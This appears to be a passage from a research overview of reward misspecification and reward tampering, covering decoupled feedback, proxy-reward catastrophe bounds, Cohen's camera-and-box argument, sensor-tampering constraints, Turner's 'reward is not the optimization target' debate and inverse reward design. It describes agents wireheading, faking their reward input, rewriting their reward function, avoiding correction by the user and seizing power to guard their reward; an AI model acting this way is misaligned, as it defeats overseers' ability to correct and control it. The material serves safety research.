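The paper's example has two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it observes 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. With decoupled feedback, it observes both states' rewards from each state, and sees 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂ both times. The table lists which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

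| True rewards of s₁ and s₂ | Corrupt states with ordinary feedback | Corrupt states with decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | s₂ | both |
| 0 and 1 | none | none |
| 1 and 0 | both | both |
| 1 and 1 | s₁ | both |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only the combination of true rewards 1 for s₁ and 0 for s₂, because it would require two corrupt states. With decoupled feedback, every combination except 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂ would require two corrupt states, so the agent knows the true rewards for certain. It didn't need to know them to act well here. It could have stayed in s₂, which is at least as good as s₁ in all three cases that ordinary feedback leaves open.

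In general, an agent with decoupled feedback can learn the whole true reward function if at least one of two conditions holds for every state:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state.
- It can observe the state's reward from more than 2q states, where at most q states are corrupt.

If a safe state is available, the agent can trust what it observes there. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, which requires more than 2q observations. At most q of them are wrong, so more than q are right, and the right ones all agree. With exactly 2q observations, the vote could be tied. The two-state example has only 2q observations of each reward, so it doesn't meet this condition. The agent succeeds there because the observations happen to agree. If they had disagreed, it couldn't have told which state was corrupt.

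Under these conditions, the agent that treats reward as evidence succeeds, and its average regret falls to zero in the long run. Everitt and colleagues think that stories and supervisors' evaluations could realistically meet the conditions. Watching a person act might not, because it mainly gives information about states that are easy to reach from the current one.

Extra observations would help the boat only if they came from something other than the game's score. The scoring rule gives points for the lagoon targets no matter where the boat is when it observes the score, so a hundred observations would all contain the same error. This violates Everitt and colleagues' assumption that most sources are correct. They say the assumption suits faulty sensors, and that mistaken evaluations probably need a different one.

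OpenAI's proposed remedies add sources of information beyond the score. The agent could imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the course, or people could rate its attempts. It could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. OpenAI warned that this inference could go wrong too. An agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for driving off the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes were much higher.

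### Proxy rewards and very capable agents

A less capable agent might never have found the lagoon. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a proxy reward gets more dangerous as the agent maximizing it gets more capable. They ask how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it.

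In their model, the true reward function R and the proxy R̃ both score outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. To say when the result is a catastrophe, they use two reference points:

- **Contemporary value** is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the objective. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
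- **Primordial value** is the best expected true reward from a fully competent agent whose objective has nothing to do with what people want. They expect this to be much lower, because such an agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of its objective.

A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold V between these two values.

Their main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that what people want is independent of what the environment makes possible. The designer also writes the proxy without knowing the environment. If the agent avoids catastrophe, then

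I(R; R̃) ≥ (1/p) × D(V, b).

I(R; R̃) is the mutual information between the two reward functions, or roughly how many bits about the true objective the designer has to supply. For any one outcome, consider the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. The highest such chance for any outcome is p. The number b is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation, and

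D(V, b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)),

which grows as the threshold rises further above b.

A simplified case explains the factor 1/p. Suppose p is 1/1,000 and all outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in most groups. Since the true rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the designer has to supply information about each one separately.

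The minimum amount of information the designer must supply depends on V, b and p. If V is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not much. Marklund and colleagues imagine a far larger requirement for a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Those are rough guesses, and the claim that no designer could supply enough information depends on them.

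It also depends on how far the agent can generalize. If true rewards are independent, an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about an almost identical one. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, where p is the chance of reaching the most attainable group. They argue that p would still be tiny, but this relies on their assumption that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If "the boat finishes the race" counted as a single group, a capable agent could reach it on almost any course, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would be only a few bits.

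The assumption that people's wishes are independent of what is possible is also doubtful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that people evolved on a planet with oxygen, which is why they both want it and have it. The paper also replaces the reference points. Performance is harmful if it is worse than deploying no agent, and it is more catastrophic the closer it falls to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. By this definition, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm but hardly causes a catastrophe.

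*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy, but the proof uses an artificial proxy that differs from human values only in a very small region around the worst outcome. According to the paper, most natural proxies will probably be well aligned if they have to satisfy a strong enough condition.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' Law. If some uninformed policies are better than others, even a proxy with very little information about the true objective can improve on the contemporary value, provided the agent doesn't optimize the proxy too hard. This resembles the case for quantilising, and the designer still has to find the right amount of optimization.

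All of this applies to a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if it keeps updating the proxy, for instance by asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open the question of when that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

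## The number on the box and the camera that reads it

Michael Cohen, a computer scientist who studies how very capable agents would behave, thinks that even a perfect reward function would leave a problem. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he complains that examples like the boat race make such failures look avoidable, as if designers only had to think harder about what to reward.

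*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from a case where the score is well chosen. A magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1, and the number is always right. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits in the picture, and the agent, a computer program, receives the result as its reward signal. Nobody can write down the rules of the world the way AlphaZero's engineers wrote down the rules of chess, so the agent has to learn which actions lead to reward.

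Suppose it has received thousands of rewards, each equal to the number on the box at the time. At least two hypotheses explain them:

- **The box hypothesis.** The reward is the number the box displays.
- **The camera hypothesis.** The reward is the number the camera sees.

An agent that acts on the box hypothesis will try to improve the world, since nothing else raises the number on the box. On the camera hypothesis, it could do just as well by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Past rewards don't favor either hypothesis, because the camera has always seen what the box displayed.

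### The paper test

The researchers' article for The Conversation describes how the agent could find out which hypothesis is true. The agent puts a piece of paper with a number on it between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.6 and the paper has a 1 on it, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which rules out the box hypothesis, and from then on it tries to maximize the number the camera reads.

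The test could have had only one result, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera. Whenever the number on the box differs from the number the camera reads, the reward matches the camera's number.

In the interview, Cohen discusses how designers might try to correct the agent by pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". The camera hypothesis then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button", which fits all the data again. Any other correction would also reach the agent as a signal, and a hypothesis about signals can be extended to cover it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent may decide people were satisfied by "the sending of the reward itself", and they write that "no observation can refute that". However, corrections make the camera hypothesis more complicated, and Cohen would like someone to investigate whether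 enough of them could make an agent dismiss it from the start.

The paper test shows what determines the reward signal, which may not be what people want. Someone who holds a match to a thermometer doesn't conclude that the room has warmed up. An agent that treats reward as evidence could reason the same way about the paper, but only if its prior already favored the idea that people cared about the box. The agent can't get that prior from the reward signal, as with the boat's mirror worlds.

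### Six assumptions

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* sets out six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It can think of hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person can.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
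4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If people can't find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the paper test. The other two make tampering catastrophic, because people would take the paper down and switch the agent off unless it could stop them. Even if people could no longer interfere, an agent that maximizes long-term reward would keep finding uses for energy, such as guarding the camera against comets to raise its chance of success from 99.9999 percent to 99.99999 percent. In the interview, Cohen identifies two critical conditions: the agent has to take the camera hypothesis seriously and have some way of gaining enough power to control its reward.

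An example shows how the assumptions about bias and cost work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work and loses one step's reward by setting up the paper. If the camera hypothesis is right, it then gains an extra 0.4 on each of its n remaining steps. If the agent gives that hypothesis probability p, the test is worthwhile when 0.4pn > 0.6, or p > 1.5/n. A probability of two in a million is enough with a million steps left, but p has to be above 0.3 with only five left.

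Designers can therefore block the argument by making an agent maximize only its next few rewards. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts. Since some model usually predicts that a new kind of action will go badly, the agent has little reason to experiment. Another of his designs seals the agent in a room with its operator and counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens.

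Chess is an exception, even if the agent has no special design. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result, and chess moves are a poor way to test the difference. Cohen expects an agent that has only ever played chess to dismiss the complicated hypothesis. He doesn't expect this of an agent that works in the wider economy, because such an agent has to understand computers and cameras anyway.

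He doubts that designers will break one of the assumptions by luck. He gave a 10 percent chance, an estimate he deliberately biased towards optimism, that every dangerously advanced agent would violate at least one of them if its makers weren't trying to avoid the problem. That figure is a personal judgment, and most of the argument's uncertainty is now in the assumptions.

### A chess agent that can fix its sensor

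Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found that understanding reward as a report on its objective isn't enough to remove an agent's motive for wireheading. Russell later hoped it would be. Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and is clever enough to alter its sensor to always report a win.

The agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. The state includes both the position on the board and the condition of the sensor. A judge scores the state by the true objective, and the sensor passes the score on, correctly or not, as the reward r̃. Let B(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r̃ | s) the probability of receiving r̃ there. A utility function u gives a score to every state, and C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true objective. Everitt and Hutter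 compare three agents by the value each assigns to an action:

- The reward maximizer uses V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r̃ | s) r̃, summed over states and rewards.
- The utility maximizer has been given a particular u and uses V(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s), summed over states.
- The value learner infers u from the reward and uses V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r̃ | s) C(u | s, r̃) u(s), summed over states, rewards and utility functions.

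The reward maximizer makes its sensor always read 1, because its formula counts only r̃. The utility maximizer has no reason to do this, because r̃ isn't in its formula, but its designer has to write u by hand. The value learner is meant to avoid both problems by learning u from rewards and using it to score the state rather than r̃.

But the value learner's formula gives the same result as the reward maximizer's. The value learner assumes that the reward it receives is the true score of the state. After receiving r̃ in state s, it therefore rules out every u that would have given s a different score. The candidates that remain all have u(s) = r̃, so their average is also r̃:

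Σ C(u | s, r̃) u(s) = r̃.

As long as at least one candidate fits the reward, replacing this sum with r̃ turns the value learner's formula into the reward maximizer's. An agent built to treat reward as evidence then has the same incentive to wirehead as one that treats reward as definition.

The agent also ends up with a false belief about its objective. Suppose it can either draw or lose, and can set its sensor however it likes. Its objective could be u₁ or u₂. A draw is worth 0 under both, but a loss is worth −1 under u₁, the true objective, and 1 under u₂. The agent initially assigns probability 2/3 to u₁ and 1/3 to u₂. If it fixes the sensor at 1 and loses on purpose, it will observe a reward of 1 after a loss. This is impossible under u₁, so the agent will become certain of u₂. It prefers to lose because, under u₂, a loss is worth more than a draw.

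A person who knew that the sensor was stuck would learn nothing from its reading. The value learner goes wrong because it treats the sensor's reading as accurate in every state, even after tampering with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter think that giving the agent an accurate account of how each state distorts the reward would probably solve the problem. But they fear this would usually be too hard, because the designer would have to recognize tampering in the agent's own description of the world, which may be the unreadable contents of a neural network.

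### A constraint on manufactured evidence

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict the agent's actions. The agent predicts its reward in a state in two ways. B(r̃ | s) comes from its model of the world, including the sensor. C(r̃ | s) is the total prior probability of the objectives that would give the state a score of r̃. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree for every reward, in every state the action might lead to.

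After a loss with a working sensor, the world model and the prior over objectives both give a 2/3 chance of a reward of −1 and a 1/3 chance of a reward of 1. With the sensor fixed at 1, the world model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while the prior still gives that reward only a 1/3 chance. The constraint therefore rules out fixing the sensor before a loss.

For the actions that remain, one can replace B(r̃ | s) with C(r̃ | s). Bayes' rule then gives

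Σ C(r̃ | s) C(u | s, r̃) = C(u), summed over rewards,

so the agent can't expect its action to shift its beliefs in any particular direction. Its value formula becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s).

The reward no longer appears in the calculation. A loss is now worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3 and a draw is worth 0, so the agent tries not to lose. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is any, but seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

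They tested this in a toy simulation with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings. One setting was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, and the other two were stuck at −3 and 3. The reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent's permitted actions usually led only to states with an accurate sensor.

The constraint needs a suitable prior C(u), though not a list of forbidden kinds of tampering. The prior has to agree with the world model whenever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter have no general method for building one. They suggest working backwards from a few states where the designer is sure that the sensor works. Two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation, which had only ten candidate objectives. They leave open whether approximate agreement would be enough, and their proof covers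 only one action and one reward.

The choice of candidate utility functions also matters, because some, such as "the camera sees a 1", directly favor tampering. That function fits every reward from an honest setup just as well as "the box displays a 1", so the designer can't use honest states to decide how to divide the prior between them. The constraint prevents an agent from manufacturing evidence, but someone still has to decide which objectives it should consider and how likely each one is.

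### Judging the future by today's reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, for example by editing its code, or it can falsify the information that the function receives, for example by putting paper in front of the camera.

To stop an agent from changing its reward function, they develop an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. Let R̃ₜ be the reward function in force at time t and sₜ the state at that time. A standard agent choosing an action at time k maximizes the sum of R̃ₜ(sₜ) over future steps, so it gains by making later reward functions more generous. The alternative agent maximizes the sum of R̃ₖ(sₜ), which scores every future state by the function in force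 at time k. If a chess agent of this kind considers rewriting its code to give 1 for a loss, it still scores the loss as −1, so it gains nothing from the rewrite.

If the reward function changes, the agent's later actions will follow the new one. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this difficulty. The agent can account for the change when it plans, or it can plan as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions.

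They compare the results on a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard reward maximizer | Changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
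| Uses the current function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores possible changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |

An agent that plans for changes to its reward function protects it from accidents, but also preserves any mistakes in it. An agent that ignores such changes accepts correction but doesn't seek it. In this example, it collects diamonds only because it happens to meet the user on its way. Neither agent is uncertain about its current objective, so both designs treat reward as the definition of the objective and change only which reward function defines it.

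Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that tries to maximize the intended reward function and treats what the user provides as evidence about it. On the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. This works if the agent knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. The designer has to specify how the user's data relate to the true objective, because the agent never observes that objective and so can't learn the relation. The agent also has a reason to seek information, which they warn could extend to forcefully interrogating the user.

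The guarantees for agents that use their current reward function depend on assumptions about that function. One is that the function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If people can inspect the function, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

The designs also don't address the paper test, because an agent can hold a 1 in front of the camera without changing the function that reads the number. Everitt and colleagues treat false information as a separate problem with its own solutions. In the essay, Cohen objects that their solution requires designers to give the agent an accurate model of its environment, which nobody can do for the real world.

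### Does training make reward the goal?

The agents discussed so far choose actions by calculating expected reward or utility. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward.

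His argument applies to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, the policy is a neural network with weights θ that gives each action a probability π(a | s). After the agent has taken action a in state s and gone on to earn a return of G, the algorithm changes the weights by

Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is a small step size and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The return determines how strongly training reinforces an action. The network's input is the state, which needn't include the reward, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or plan to obtain it.

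Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to do this, which probably has to do with recognizing trash and picking it up. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. It could press the button itself, but this would mainly train it to press the button more. If it has come to care about cleaning up trash, it has a reason not to press the button, because its future self would leave the trash where it was.

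Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. Some algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly, and an agent that never presses the button is never reinforced for pressing it.

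Turner doesn't rule out agents that optimize reward. He suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, and he expects trained agents to care about reward to some lesser degree. He also agrees that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly general agent, would take control of its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had reviewed the arguments that AIXI would seek unlimited power to do so. But AIXI maximizes reward by design, and Turner knows of no reason to think that trained systems become more like it as they improve. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the world.

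### Agents that plan with a model of their reward

Cohen replies with a task in which an agent has to learn what produces reward. The agent keeps getting new video games and can play each one only 50 times. To do well, it has to spend the first few attempts finding out what raises the score and the rest raising it. Cohen argues that this amounts to deliberately maximizing reward, and that an agent that has learned to do it in games would try it elsewhere. He agrees that a chess agent might simply want to win, but he describes such an agent as having an enormous bias towards one hypothesis about where reward comes from.

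The video games show that a capable agent may have to use reward as information, but not that it would choose a high score over a well-played game, as Turner's reward optimizer would. People learning a new game also watch the score, but most wouldn't enjoy editing it. Cohen attributes this to inborn instincts that a pure reinforcement learner would lack. Turner thinks people learn most of their values by reinforcement, which would make their lack of interest in editing the score evidence for his view.

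The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Turner's essay, argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor choosing actions that way over time. Suppose a person rewards a cleaning robot whenever the room looks tidy. A robot that predicts the person's reaction will push trash under the sofa when that is quicker, and earn slightly more reward than one that always uses the trash can. Turner's supporters reply that a robot that already cares about tidying might avoid trying this, so training would never reinforce it. Christiano thinks this could work only if reward and task matched perfectly during training. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, doubts that they would, because a reward-seeking agent could nearly always find small differences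 to exploit.

Turner's note doesn't cover agents that, like MuZero, learn a model of their reward and plan with it. Steve Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains why even these agents might not aim at the reward signal. They can't look up the reward of an imagined plan, so they rely on learned predictions attached to concepts such as candy or friendship. Learning changes those predictions only when a reward differs from what the agent expected. A child who learns that candy is rewarding may discover years later that certain brain signals go with the same reward. By then, the idea of candy already predicts the reward correctly, so there is no error to correct and the idea of the brain signals doesn't become attractive.

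Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". He expects it to leave many agents with a weak desire for reward alongside other desires, as in most people.

An agent that learned in this way might never test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. If it first associated reward with the number on the box, the camera hypothesis would explain nothing that the agent hadn't already predicted. Cohen would call the agent biased against a reasonable hypothesis, and he argues that an agent which dismisses such hypotheses will be less competent in general. But the bias may not last. If a sheet of paper with a 1 on it fell in front of the camera, the agent would receive more reward than it had predicted, and it would start learning again with the paper in view. Whether large trained networks keep their first associations or learn to pursue the signal is an empirical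 question, which researchers can study in coding agents with access to the tests that score them.

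## The robot and the lava: treating a written reward as evidence

Alice, an engineer, programs a robot to navigate to a target outdoors. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favors reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot does well in her tests. Then someone sends it to Hawaii, where a strip of lava lies between it and the target. Alice never thought about lava, so the reward her function gives for crossing it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it.

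This is the main example in *Inverse Reward Design*. The term means inferring the true reward function from the one someone wrote and the environment they wrote it for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that where Alice tested her reward function should determine how far the robot trusts it. The robot would rely on it only in the kinds of situation she had in mind, whereas Everitt and Hutter's value learner trusted its sensor everywhere.

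### Working back from what Alice wrote

The robot describes a route by counting its features, such as steps, cells of grass and cells of lava. Each feature has a weight, and the reward for a route is the sum of the counts multiplied by their weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward function the better it makes the robot behave in training, judged by what she really wants:

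P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β E[w · φ(ξ)])

- w is the list of true weights, and w̃ is the list Alice wrote.
- M is the training environment.
- ξ is a route through M, and φ(ξ) is its list of feature counts, so w · φ(ξ) is the true reward for that route.
- E is the average over the routes that Alice expects the robot to take through M if it follows w̃.
- β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. If β is 0 she picks one at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks one that works well in M.
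- ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose that in training the robot can either cross two cells of grass or take four extra steps to go round them, and that each extra step has a reward of −1. Alice chooses between two reward functions, one that sends the robot across and one that sends it round, and β is 1. Going round has a true reward of −4, while crossing has a true reward of twice the weight on grass. The chance that she writes the function that sends the robot round is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹⁰), or 99.8 percent, if that weight is −5, and 12 percent if it is −1. When the robot finds that she wrote this function, it should raise the odds that the weight is −5 rather than −1 about eightfold.

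The robot learns nothing like this about lava. No route through the training environment touches lava, so the lava count in φ(ξ) is always 0, and the true weight on lava adds nothing to any route's reward, whether it is −10 or +10. Alice would have been equally likely to write the same function in either case, so the robot's probabilities for the lava weight stay at their prior values, unless the prior links lava to something that was in the training environment, such as grass. Even if her function includes a number for lava, the robot can't learn anything from that number, because she never saw it make a difference.

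The exact answer takes a lot of computation, because the robot would have to work out how it would behave under every reward function Alice might have written. One of the paper's approximations avoids this. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the function Alice did write, then treats that behavior as if she had demonstrated it β times.

### Crossing or going round

Suppose that under the robot's prior, the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. Each step has a reward of −1, and crossing one cell of lava saves two steps. The table compares crossing with going round.

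| True weight on lava | Reward for crossing, relative to going round |
|---|---|
| −10 | −8 |
| 0 | +2 |
| +10 | +12 |

A planner that maximizes expected reward crosses the lava, because the average is +2. It would do the same if it were certain that the weight was 0, so correctly inferring that it has no information about lava does not keep the robot out. A planner that guards against the worst case goes round, because the worst outcome is −8 if it crosses and 0 if it goes round.

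As with the dinner robot's phone call, an expected-reward planner may do better to ask first. If it went round only when Alice said −10, it would earn (0 + 2 + 12)/3, or about 4.7 on average, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than about 2.7. Uncertainty about lava therefore changes the robot's behavior only if the robot can learn more, as Russell pointed out, or if it is cautious.

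In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the host asked Dylan Hadfield-Menell why a robot shouldn't simply maximize expected reward. He agreed that, for all the robot knows, the strange terrain could be a magic carpet that carries it straight to its goal. But he thinks the problem is the symmetrical prior, because real surprises include rare disasters that aren't balanced by equally large windfalls. If the probability of −10 rises to a half and the other two weights split the rest equally, the average lava weight is −2.5, and a planner that maximizes expected reward also goes around the lava. He sees caution as a way to allow for disasters without specifying exactly how likely they are.

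*SIGMA* (2026) quotes a specification for an AI model's behavior that gives a different reason. When harm might be irreversible, the model should accept a worse expected outcome to reduce variance, because people can usually come back to a missed opportunity but can't undo a catastrophe. If Alice's robot avoids the lava now and she later tells it that lava is harmless, it can still cross next week.

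### Worst compared with what

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at worst-case planning failed completely, and it took him a long time to find out why. Adding the same number to every route's reward doesn't change which route scores highest, so the robot can't tell from the evidence which version of the reward function is right. This doesn't affect an expected-reward planner, but a worst-case planner compares numbers from different reward functions, so the added numbers can change its choice.

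In the lava example, suppose we add 20 to both routes under the hypothesis that lava is worth −10. Crossing then scores 12 and going round scores 20, so going round is still better under that hypothesis. But the worst score for crossing is now 2, from the hypothesis that lava is worth 0, and the worst score for going round is 0, so the worst-case planner crosses.

To prevent this, the designer has to choose something that every candidate reward function gives the same score. The original example used the route round the lava, which scored 0 under each candidate. If the designer chooses the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If she chooses its average behavior in training, it tries to do something similar. The second option worked best in a preliminary comparison, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the test maps being much like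 the training maps. A robot that treats reward as evidence therefore still needs its designer to decide what it should do when the evidence leaves it unsure.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids that they call Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared their robot with one that took the written reward literally. There were four conditions:

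- **Side effects.** The robot can tell all the terrains apart, including lava, but there is no lava in training.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors identify the terrain and always agree in training. On the test maps, lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot has no lava detector. It receives 50 numbers from each cell, and each terrain tends to produce different ones. The designer takes 1,000 examples of familiar terrain and fits a weighted sum of the numbers that gives about 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
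- **Classifier features.** A classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the designer attaches the same three rewards to the labels.

In the first two conditions, the robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided lava. When the sensors disagreed, it went to a target that both recognized. An agent in the boat race could hedge similarly by looking for a route that would both earn a high score and win the race.

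The results with raw observations were about as good. The robot had no concept of lava, but lava produced combinations of numbers that hadn't appeared in training. Weights that penalized those combinations were as likely as the ones the designer had fitted, so a cautious robot avoided the lava.

Both robots did worse with classifier features. The classifier has to label lava as dirt, grass or target, and with several lava cells on a map there is a fair chance it labels at least one as a target. The literal robot then heads for that cell. The other robot's inference also gets harder, because the robot considers only weighted sums of the raw numbers, while the designer's reward depends on labels that no weighted sum reproduces exactly. It has to find sums that roughly match the behavior her reward produces before it can tell where those sums disagree.

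These experiments involved no human designers, and in the first two conditions the experimenters picked the written reward at random. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the robot reached its target, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

### What caution costs

A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. In the lava example, the robot gives up 2 units of reward on average by going around the lava, and 12 if lava turns out to be worth +10.

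*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tests nearly the same choice with a robot that learns from a demonstration instead of a written reward. The robot knows roughly what every tile on a small grid is worth except one. Its prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the demonstration doesn't settle whether the tile is worth crossing. When the robot plans with the average reward, it values crossing at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it crosses. If it instead subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it goes round.

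They also compared the two kinds of planning on 100 random grids, using a scale on which random behavior scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. Planning with the average scored 70.8. A cautious policy, which maximized its average result over the worst 10 percent of possibilities, scored 66.9. In those worst cases it scored 49.7, compared with 49.0 for planning with the average, a difference well within the margin of error. Caution probably helped so little because all the tiles' rewards came from the same bell curve, and no tile was as disastrous as lava.

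A designer can also vary the amount of caution. *TravSUITE* (2026) describes a driving system that learns how hard different terrain is to cross and how certain each estimate is. It accepts less risk when the vehicle is moving fast and more when the vehicle is making little progress, which should help a cautious vehicle that gets stuck. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead proposes caution during training, with the agent learning less from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

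### Mistakes the robot doesn't allow for

Inverse reward design works only if the true reward function, or something close to it, is among the candidates. Suppose the robot sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of the three would rank terrains as Alice does, so the robot would be choosing between candidates that were all wrong. Hadfield-Menell says in the interview that a system missing relevant features can end up "confidently wrong".

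The model also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random and independent. If Alice consistently understates how much she minds grass, each new reward function she writes repeats the error. The robot would count every repetition as new evidence and become more certain of the wrong weight.

### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot's uncertainty would be most useful for asking the designer further questions. Another way to get more evidence from her is to have her write several reward functions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write one for each training environment, then combined them by multiplying their likelihoods. Thirty people did this for a grid and 60 for a simulated robot arm. On average, they took 51.4 percent less time than when they wrote a single function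 for all the environments, and the resulting rewards had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. The robot planned with the average reward, so the improvement came from better evidence rather than caution. But the participants were copying a route the experimenters showed them, which is easier than working out what they wanted.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the program chooses what to ask. In one example, Alice is training an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights on price and layovers until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop, and doesn't notice that she has left overnight flights out of the reward. Later the assistant buys her a cheap overnight flight. Ordinary inverse reward design can't correct this, because her reward function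 shows only that she likes the $7 flight best.

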